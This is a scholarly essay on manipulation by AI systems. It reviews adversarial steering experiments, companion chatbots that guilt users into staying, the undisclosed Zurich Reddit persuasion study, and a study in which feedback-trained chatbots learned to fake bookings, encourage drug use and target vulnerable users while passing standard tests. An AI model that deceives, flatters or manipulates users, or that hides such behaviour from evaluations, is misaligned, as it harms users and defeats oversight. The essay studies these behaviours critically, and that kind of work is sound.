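A system can steer people even if no one has answered these questions. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such systems in two stages. They first trained a neural network to predict what people would do next in a simple task, using records of people who had done it normally. They then used this network as a simulated person to train a second system, the adversary, rewarding it whenever the simulated person did what they wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

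In one task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and earned a cent for each smiley face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side but could choose when. The 157 people who faced it picked its target side 70% of the time, whereas one might expect about half without steering. Its main tactic was to place rewards on the target side when the person was likely to choose that side, and to use up the other side's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose the other side.

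In another task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one, over 350 trials. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it did not see how the person responded. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could give some of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the gift, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. Another adversary used the same model of people but was trained to equalise the two players' earnings. The gap in earnings was smaller with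 this adversary than with random repayments.

Only the key-pressing task had an agreed standard of error, because its instructions told people when to press. It is much less clear that the people choosing between squares were biased. They saw only the outcome of the side they picked. Someone who assumes that each side has fixed odds, and sees the left pay often and the right almost never, has good evidence for choosing the left. She is like the buyer who saw one successful drug trial and did not know about the other. On a stricter model, under which she should allow for a hostile opponent, she was too trusting. The adversary did not need to classify her choice as reasoning or bias in order to exploit it. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the characteristics it exploited may be generalised versions of the familiar cognitive biases, but they leave the relationship for future research.

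The adversary's strategy was partly specific to people. When the researchers used it against a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for an adversary trained for that algorithm. A developer could therefore test whether a steering system depends on human quirks by running it against simulated learners with different flaws. But an honest teacher also depends on how people learn, and might do no better with a learning algorithm.

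Dezfouli and colleagues needed a separate predictive network for each task, but more general models now exist. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people. For people whose data was not used in training, Centaur predicted responses better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the response a person actually made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments that were not in its training data.

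The training scored Centaur only on how well it predicted human responses, whether people reached them by careful calculation or through anchoring. The savings company could describe its user to such a model, draft fifty notifications, and send the one with the highest predicted chance that she takes the £10. This procedure would not represent whether the message informed, tempted or confused her, so an auditor who searched the system for a component that exploits a bias would not find one.

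The auditor could add a standard afterwards, such as whether a message makes people more or less likely to reach the right answer. This would work for the logic problems on which Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, but not for the choice between £10 now and £15 in five days, which has no right answer.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make a related criticism of Centaur as a theory of the mind, calling it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of cognition should rule some behaviour out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but they expect that Centaur could be trained to reproduce almost any regular pattern. They add that "bounded rationality" means something only if one specifies the bounds. This matters for the resource-rational reading of the savings example, in which taking the £10 was sensible because checking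 the terms would have taken effort worth more than £3 to the user. Centaur could predict her choice without representing that effort.

Other critics doubt that Centaur imitates people well enough. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a series of choices. In one of their tests, one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 trials. People usually switch options within several trials of the swap. A crude model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right on nearly every trial, but playing by itself it would tend never to switch. When Centaur played by itself, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option. It also failed to reproduce people's pattern of exploration in another task from its training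 data, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration there. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur's fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions.

The distinction Namazova and colleagues draw between predicting behaviour and generating it matters differently for short and long influence. Picking one notification requires only a prediction of the next response. The adversary in the trust game had to plan over ten rounds, and its training relied on a simulated person who reacted plausibly to everything it had done so far. Centaur's weakness in generating behaviour would make it poorly suited to that kind of training, though the weakness may not be general. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on Centaur's simulated participants, and the researchers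 tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The researchers report that such theories can generalise to humans. An explicit theory would at least show an auditor which features of an offer influence people, although someone would still have to judge which of those features should.

### Which reasons count

Philosophers face the same problem when they define manipulation as interference with someone's response to her reasons. The case of Janice, the embezzler, depended on whether moral or prudential reasons count. The savings example depends on three other notions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: subjective, objective and ecological reasons.

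A person's subjective reasons depend on what she believes and wants. On day 30 she wants the £10 more, so the app helped her act on those reasons, unless her plan from a month earlier still counts among them. If £15 in five days is better for her, the app drew her away from her objective reasons, which depend on the facts regardless of what she thinks of them. Ecological rationality concerns whether a way of deciding works in a person's environment. Taking money in hand works where 40% of promises fail, so by this standard she decided well. Her complaint would be that the company put her in a situation where a good rule gives a bad result.

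These notions correspond only roughly to the human models. The explicit-bias model resembles an objective standard because the best choice under it can differ from what she wants at the time. But it still uses her own utilities, so if she hated money, the £15 would not be the best choice.

Accounts that examine the influencer seem to avoid the choice, but Klenk's still depends on it. In 1996 Noggle adopted the influencer's standard, under which manipulation depends on what the company believes the user has most reason to do. An internal memo stating that most users would be better off waiting would be strong evidence of manipulation. But by this standard, a company that sincerely believed customers always judge correctly at the time would never manipulate them this way, however many later regretted their decision. Klenk would ask whether the company chose its timing without regard to whether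 the offer revealed a reason to the user, which we can't answer without knowing whether wanting money now is a reason or a temptation.

The disagreement does have limits. Suppose the £10 offer stays the same and the later bonus varies. Each standard then gives a different point at which waiting becomes the better choice on day 30:

| Standard | Waiting is better if the later bonus is above |
|---|---|
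| The amount of money | £10 |
| Her preference a month ahead | £11.43 |
| The best rule where 40% of promises fail | £16.67 |
| Her preference on the day | £20 |

At £15 the standards conflict. At £30 they all favour waiting, so an app that urged her to take the £10 would be steering her against her reasons by every standard. A developer can test an app on cases like that without deciding which model of the user is right. Between £10 and £20 somebody has to choose a standard, and a company that saves money on every early withdrawal has an interest in choosing her preference on the day.

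## Open emotional pressure and hidden authorship

The savings app's user could read the whole offer she received on day 30, but she could not see that the company had picked that day because it expected her to give in. One popular theory defines manipulation as influence that its target does not notice. On that theory, only something hidden like this could make the offer manipulative.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

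Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend the best-known version of this theory in *Online Manipulation*. They describe manipulation as covertly subverting another person's decision-making power, whereas persuasion appeals to that power openly. A manipulator exploits a weakness in how the target thinks or feels, without the target knowing it. The theory covers more than deception, because the target need not end up with a false belief.

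Susser and colleagues use "hidden" fairly strictly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* quotes a passage with two conditions: the target is not consciously aware of the influence, and she could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. Someone who overlooks the word "sponsored" above a search result meets the first condition but not the second. Susser and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target remains unaware, so a trick she sees through is only an attempt at manipulation.

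Belohrad's view, which Gregory Whitfield shares, is narrower because it requires the influencer's intention to be hidden. The two versions can give different results. If a house buyer doesn't notice the smell of baking but knows that the agent wants to sell, the process is hidden but the intention is not.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, because they class any influence a person knows about as persuasion or coercion. They add that covertness matters under any definition, because a person can't consent to an influence she doesn't know about and may fail to resist it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a companion article to *Online Manipulation*, similarly regards the threat to autonomy as a deeper harm than any financial loss. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that manipulation can leave its target fully autonomous, so anyone who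 alleges a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence for it.

### Guilt and curiosity at the goodbye

Some chatbots openly apply emotional pressure. People use companion apps for friendship, romance or support, and the companies that make them earn money mostly from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversation records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

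The researchers then tested six popular apps, with the language model GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They classified 59% of replies as manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The average was 37.4% without Flourish and about 31% with it. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

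These figures describe how the apps replied to a simulated new user after a few messages. They do not measure how often real users receive such replies, which may depend on the character they choose and how long they have been talking to it.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Participants then sent a goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a bonus for the extra time but did not mention it in advance.

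| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint: describes grabbing the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond: complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
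| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply, but people who stayed longer had not always changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In about 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were going, so some of the extra engagement was a second goodbye. About 43% replied politely, and one wrote "You take care of yourself too". The neutral reply also closed the conversation, whereas most of the others invited an answer. The study didn't test a friendly question such as "What are you doing later?", which might also have prompted extra messages, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from emotional pressure.

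Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity statistically explained part of the effect of the missing-out line, and anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter little after one short conversation, but it might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

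### What the user cannot see

The guilt lines do not fit the theory of hidden influence well. A user who wonders why she is still typing can probably answer at once that it felt rude to leave. She is aware of the influence, or could easily become aware of it, so the line does not meet Susser and colleagues' test for hidden influence. Yet their own examples of troubling influence include a similar case. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app displayed messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The drivers could read the message, but perhaps did not realise that the target was arbitrary or that it exploited people's preoccupation with goals.

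A defender of the theory can look for something comparable in the farewells. The missing-out line implies that the chatbot already has something to tell the user, but a language model ordinarily generates its next message only after she replies, so there may be nothing to tell her yet. "I need you" is false if the chatbot has no needs, though the user may not believe it anyway. Trickery accounts can cover both lines when they mislead her. But the reply about grabbing her arm hides nothing, since she knows that Jessie has no hands.

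The company's wish to keep her talking is another candidate for the hidden aim. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, doubt that such aims are still secret, and ask whether people really don't know what Netflix's autoplay and Facebook's feed are for. It is also unclear whose intention would be hidden in the farewells. De Freitas and colleagues infer a motive from how the apps make money, but their test of the apps can't show that anybody designed these replies. If nobody did, there is no human intention for the views of Belohrad and Whitfield to apply to.

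The missing-out line does support a weaker claim, which Klenk attributes to Marcia Baron, that manipulation typically works best when it is hidden. That line kept people longest, and only about 4% of those who continued reacted negatively, compared with a third of those who received the line about restraint. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that coercive or needy language made people feel most manipulated and most inclined to abandon the app.

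### Pressure that leaves a choice

Pressure accounts explain the guilt lines without assuming that anything is hidden. On these accounts, a manipulator makes refusal worse for the target but still acceptable. One example is the patient who takes a drug because his doctor would be upset if he refused. Jongepier and Klenk report that Allen Wood places this kind of influence on a scale with coercion. Baron suggests that at some point the two may become indistinguishable.

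Suppose a companion app's user values logging off at 5 and staying at 3. A guilt-inducing line that makes logging off feel slightly rude might lower its value to 4, and she would still log off. A line that makes it feel cruel might lower the value to 2, and she would stay. A threat to publish her private messages might lower it to −50, and most people would call that coercion. The calculation is the same in each case, so a pressure account needs a way to distinguish ordinary, manipulative and coercive reductions in value.

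The lower boundary is especially hard to draw. A friend who is visibly sad to see the daughter go also makes it harder for her to leave. We might say that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer creates the distress in order to get his way. That would excuse the friend, whose sadness is real. But it might also excuse the father who told his daughter all weekend that her parents would be sick with fear if she travelled, since they may really have been afraid. A better rule might depend on how he used the fear, for example whether he kept bringing it up long after she had understood.

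Pressure is also only part of the story. The missing-out line puts little of it on a user and relies on curiosity instead.

### Klenk's case against hiddenness

Klenk's best counterexamples involve people who understand what is happening and give in anyway. In a case he takes from Gorin, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding what he wants. After a stressful event she starts drinking, her work suffers, and he gets the promotion. He does not coerce her, because she could have refused every drink, and he does not persuade her in any sense that involves her assent. So the case also seems to fit neither of the two options that Carroll and colleagues allow for influence people know about.

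In another case, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. This example is less convincing because the advertisements may have prompted her to think about something she cared about, and Klenk leaves open how they affected her.

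Klenk also argues that the theory makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence, when it should depend on what the influencer does. Suppose a car salesman asks two buyers to imagine what their colleagues would think of seeing them in an expensive model. One buyer recognises the appeal to her pride and the other doesn't. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the salesman manipulated only the second buyer, though he did the same thing to both.

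This argument is weaker than the counterexamples. Someone whose lie nobody believes has lied without deceiving anyone, and few people find that strange. Defenders could likewise say that the salesman acted manipulatively towards both buyers but manipulated only one. Klenk is sympathetic to this kind of distinction but denies that it rescues the theory. The distinction does not help with the recovering alcoholic, because her colleague succeeded even though she saw through him.

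Jongepier and Klenk describe other replies. One classes open pressure as coercion, but the companion app's user can close the app whenever she likes. Another requires only that the influencer means to hide something, which would excuse the colleague who hid nothing. The most promising reply distinguishes knowing something in general from being aware of it in the moment. A lonely user at midnight may know that an app tries to hold her attention and still lose sight of this while absorbed in a conversation. But applying this reply to the alcoholic would mean calling the influence hidden just because she gave in to it, and then no evidence could count against the theory.

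Because Klenk does not require manipulation to be hidden, he needs another way to separate it from coercion. His carelessness account treats manipulation as a broad category that may include coercion, which adds force. A regulator who wanted separate rules for the two would still have to distinguish them.

### Undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

Users of the companion apps at least know that they are talking to a machine. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments, which they posted from multiple accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful reply a "delta". The researchers did not tell the users or the volunteer moderators, whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

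The experiment compared three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

Some accounts had invented identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it, so a person approved these claims. They also falsely stated in their instructions to the models that the users had given informed consent.

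In a draft summary, the researchers reported that personalised replies earned a delta about 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third kind 9%. Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time, so the researchers claimed that AI replies were three to six times as persuasive. That comparison calls for caution because human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, whereas the researchers sent a carefully generated reply to each post they selected. The researchers also withdrew the work before any journal had reviewed it.

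The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent and had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After widespread criticism, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

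The lack of consent was a wrong in research ethics whether or not the comments manipulated anyone. To decide whether they did, we have to separate three things that the experiment combined:

- Hidden authorship gave readers a false belief about who was arguing with them. A reader could still assess an argument that relied only on public facts.
- A false biography gave readers false evidence. If a trauma counsellor describes what she has seen in her patients, her experience is a reason to believe her. Here there was no counsellor and there were no patients.
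- The arguments themselves could be good or bad, whoever wrote them.

Under trickery accounts, the biographies most clearly count as manipulation, because they led readers to give weight to experience that nobody had. Hidden authorship alone is harder to classify. Klenk points out in his article on generative AI that if an influence counts as hidden whenever people don't know how it was produced, then all undeclared AI output that influences people is manipulation. That would include his example of a health assistant that displays an accurate salt content without an AI label. On the forum, though, authorship mattered for reasons besides accuracy. People were giving their time to what they thought was a conversation with another person, and many would have refused to debate a machine.

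The Zurich experiment can't show which of the three elements led users to award deltas, because it had no group that saw the same arguments labeled as AI-written and no group that saw them without the biographies.

### Measuring what is hidden

To measure covertness, an investigator has to say what might be hidden. The cases so far suggest four possibilities, and each needs a separate question and check.

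| What may be hidden | Question for the target | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what wrote this? | Compare the answer with the true author |
| Aim | What was it trying to get you to do? | Compare the answer with the system's instructions or reward |
| Mechanism | What changed your mind or kept you here? | Remove that feature for other people and see whether the effect shrinks |
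| Selection | What might have been left out? | Compare the answer with the full set of facts |

The Zurich researchers reported that no forum user had raised concerns about AI authorship, but this is weak evidence because nobody had asked them. Asking creates problems too. Carroll and colleagues warn that people tend to agree when asked whether a system influenced them, and that they may be wrong about how the system works. Sometimes even the designers don't know how it works, so there is no correct answer to compare with. An open question asked before any explanation avoids some of these problems. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* used one, asking participants to say in their own words what the AI assistant had been trying to achieve.

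A second approach is to disclose one hidden element to half the targets and see how much of the effect disappears:

share that disclosure removes = 1 − (effect with disclosure / effect without it)

A result near 1 would suggest that the influence depended on concealment, and a result near 0 that it works just as well in the open. The measure doesn't show whether people had noticed the influence on their own, so it complements the questions but can't replace them.

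### What disclosure changes

Experiments have found that telling people a message comes from an AI makes little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. Most of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found much the same with 955 people in *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human*. A model's arguments against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs worked about equally well whether the researchers presented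 the model as an AI or as a human expert.

If these results carry over to r/changemyview, hiding the authorship may have done little to make the arguments more persuasive. The results are weaker evidence about the invented biographies, because an honest label would have exposed the supposed rape victim and counsellor as fictions, and neither experiment tested such personal testimony. Participants in these studies also had to read the message or take part in the conversation, whereas a forum user who saw the label could have scrolled past.

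Disclosing the aim and tactics has a much larger effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful goal, such as taking high financial risks. After its third reply, half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on they could see which replies used a tactic and what hidden aim each might serve. On a 100-point scale, participants without these disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and those with them moved 3.3 points. By the formula above, disclosure removed 78% of the shift.

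That figure does not isolate the effect of concealment, because the disclosures also warned participants that the chatbot was untrustworthy, which is a good reason to discount its advice. The remaining 3.3 points also do not show that manipulation works when people know about it, because participants had read three replies before the first notice. Their plans to follow the advice changed less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions. Participants who knew about the tactics still answered cooperatively in about 39% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

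Such disclosures would be hard to provide outside a laboratory. The experiment's interface could show the tactic behind each reply because the chatbot recorded its plan before writing. When two researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

The chatbot in the experiment was also subtler than the companion apps. Pilot participants had often recognised the manipulation in an earlier version without the disclosures, which then told them little, so the researchers made the manipulation less obvious. To test whether the guilt lines depend on concealment, a developer could add a note under half of them explaining that the app outputs such lines to keep people talking, and compare how many users stay with and without the note.

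## Manipulation learned in training without a plan to manipulate

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had designed the companion apps' guilt-inducing farewells, and perhaps nobody had. A developer who trains a chatbot on users' approval can get manipulative replies without intending to, because users approve of some of them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to users played by other language models, which gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the well-rated replies and away from the badly rated ones, then began another round.

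In one setting, users asked for a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often reported bookings it had never made, or discouraged the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another setting, users strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them.

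Few real people would reward such encouragement, so the researchers varied how many simulated users did. When only 2% of them did, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the best ratings: among 1,000 users, encouraging everyone would displease 980, and advising everyone sensibly would displease 20. The descriptions of the users who rewarded encouragement usually implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without this clue.

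Such targeting is hard to detect. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The remedies worked only partly. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped inventing bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling.

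No human user took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but the experiments can't show how large the minority is.

### Sycophancy and its effects on users

A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the update made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It believed these changes together had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

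Users may well reward sycophancy. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

Several studies suggest that sycophancy can damage users' beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule, much as if they had seen only confirming evidence. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), more of the wrong beliefs held by novices solving problems became neutral or correct with a less sycophantic chatbot than with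 a more sycophantic one. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), even users with no cognitive bias could spiral into a false belief. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic made this much less likely but did not protect them completely.

Evidence about decisions is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants tasks such as investing money or sharing it with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations relative to having no chat. The chats also improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer.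 Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic still made choices converge less, though they were no further apart than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the information in the advice generally outweighed its slant. Whether the slant harmed anyone therefore depends on the baseline, as it did for the insurance buyer. Participants seem to have done better than with no advice, but they might have done better still if the chatbot had presented the same information evenly, which the experiment did not test.

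Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people prefer sycophancy. Both findings could be true if people like some validation but dislike a lot of it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, training on ratings would tend to keep models near that level, whether or not it was good for users.

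### Two formal tests of intent

Did a chatbot trained in this way intend to manipulate anyone? Suppose a user shows it a weak business plan, and it can reply with flattery or an honest assessment. Its reward is 1 if she approves of the reply and 0 otherwise. Among 100 such users, 60 would approve of either reply, 20 only of flattery, and 20 of neither. Flattery therefore wins approval 80% of the time and honesty 60%, so the chatbot flatters. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 would invest their savings in the plan after flattery, but only 10 would after an honest assessment.

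Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her action made no difference to it. They turn this into a test of whether an agent intended to affect some feature of the world:

1. Choose the alternative actions to compare with the actual one. Here the alternative is honesty.
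2. Fix the feature at the value it would have had under the actual action, and calculate how well the alternative would then have done.
3. If the alternative becomes at least as good as the actual action, the agent intended to affect that feature, provided that fixing something less would not have been enough.

If we hold approvals fixed at 80, the chatbot gets them whether it flatters users or is honest. It then has no reason to flatter, so it intended to affect approval. If we instead hold the users' investments fixed, 40 people invest no matter what the chatbot says, but honesty still gets it only 60 approvals, compared with 80 for flattery. The chatbot would still flatter, so the bad investments were a side effect.

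Sometimes the test must fix more than one feature to remove the reason for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so the test fixes both deaths together.

The choice of alternatives can also change which results count as intended. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results. But if everyone expected him to take a different job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her. For the chatbot, an honest answer is a sensible comparison because we want to know why it flattered the user instead.

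This test identifies what an agent meant to affect, but not which result it wanted. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether he survives, but if he dies, she did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition that requires the intended result to be the best one possible for the agent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this definition can pick out results the agent has no power over. For example, a video recommender might do best when a user falls asleep with the app running, even though it did not put her to sleep.

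Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing particular outcomes in particular circumstances. On their definition, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that action just as good. In symbols, with U for the reward and Y for the outcome, the condition is

E[U if it flatters] ≤ E[U if it is honest, with Y as flattery would have made it]

As before, no smaller set may satisfy the condition, and this now applies to the set of circumstances as well. To bring honesty up to 80 approvals, it is enough to guarantee approval from the 20 users who approve only of flattery. The chatbot therefore intended to cause those 20 users to approve, but not the 60 who would have approved anyway.

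The definition also covers means to an end. Suppose those 20 users approve because flattery convinces them that their plans are good. If they were guaranteed to hold this belief after the honest reply, they would approve of that reply too, so under the definition the chatbot intended the belief.

| What we guarantee under the honest reply | Approvals for honesty | Approvals for flattery | Did the chatbot intend it? |
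|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 80 | |
| Approval, as under flattery | 80 | 80 | Yes |
| Belief that the plan is good, as under flattery | 80 | 80 | Yes, as a means |
| Investments, as under flattery | 60 | 80 | No |

The chatbot still did not intend the users to be mistaken. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward, which is also the condition for a diagram to allow an incentive. The users' belief lies on such a path, but its falsity does not, because the chatbot would have earned the same approval if the plan had been excellent.

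### Between intent and accident

A system can therefore intend to win approval, and even to produce a particular belief, without intending to damage anyone's reasoning. A definition that requires an intention to mislead or to impair judgement would not count this chatbot as manipulative, even though the chatbot leaves 20 people with an unfounded belief and 30 more with bad investments.

Without an intent requirement, a definition of manipulation can include accidents. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. The output looks deceitful, but nothing in the program selected it for its effect on anyone. Kenton and colleagues' benefit clause excludes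 accidents that bring a system no benefit, but not accidents that happen to benefit it. For example, if a chatbot misreads a spreadsheet, praises a bad plan by mistake and gets a thumbs-up, it has benefited from the user's false belief.

A definition could instead require that the system intend to influence someone and be at fault in how it does so. Carroll and colleagues attribute a view like this to Marcia Baron, who holds that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. The chatbot has such an aim, at least by the formal tests. But recklessness usually means being aware of a risk and taking it anyway, and it is unclear whether the chatbot is aware of any risk to its users.

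Williams and colleagues looked for evidence of intent by having one of their models write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and quite often included a willingness to deceive the user for their own benefit. It rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Taken at face value, this suggests misguided paternalism more than reckless flattery. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

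Recklessness applies more easily to the developer, who can read about these risks before training on ratings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a measure of blame that does not depend on intent. It starts with how much the action raised the probability of the bad result, which here is 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points. Blame is lower if the better action would have been more burdensome for the agent. They also let the calculation use the probabilities a person should have had. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings that came with it, and his sincere belief that it is safe does not excuse him. A developer who never checked for sycophancy would be in a similar position.

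The developer could be to blame for the chatbot's replies even if they are not manipulation, just as someone who carelessly sells faulty brakes is to blame without manipulating anyone. Klenk describes a website owner who lets software test several designs and automatically adopt the one that sells most. The winning design may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, even if the owner never meant to trick anyone. Klenk thinks the owner may still have acted manipulatively, because he was indifferent to how the design worked.

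### Can a machine manipulate?

On Noggle's version of the trickery account, a manipulator moves someone away from what the manipulator regards as ideal. A chatbot may have no view about how confident someone should be in her business plan. If so, it cannot manipulate her in this sense, however much it misleads her. One could accept this and say that only people manipulate, sometimes using machines as tools. That view fits a fraudster who has a chatbot write his messages well, but it fits less well when a developer wanted a helpful product and ended up with one that flatters its users. Klenk cites Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that some AI manipulation is "emergent" and does not reduce to any human's intentions.

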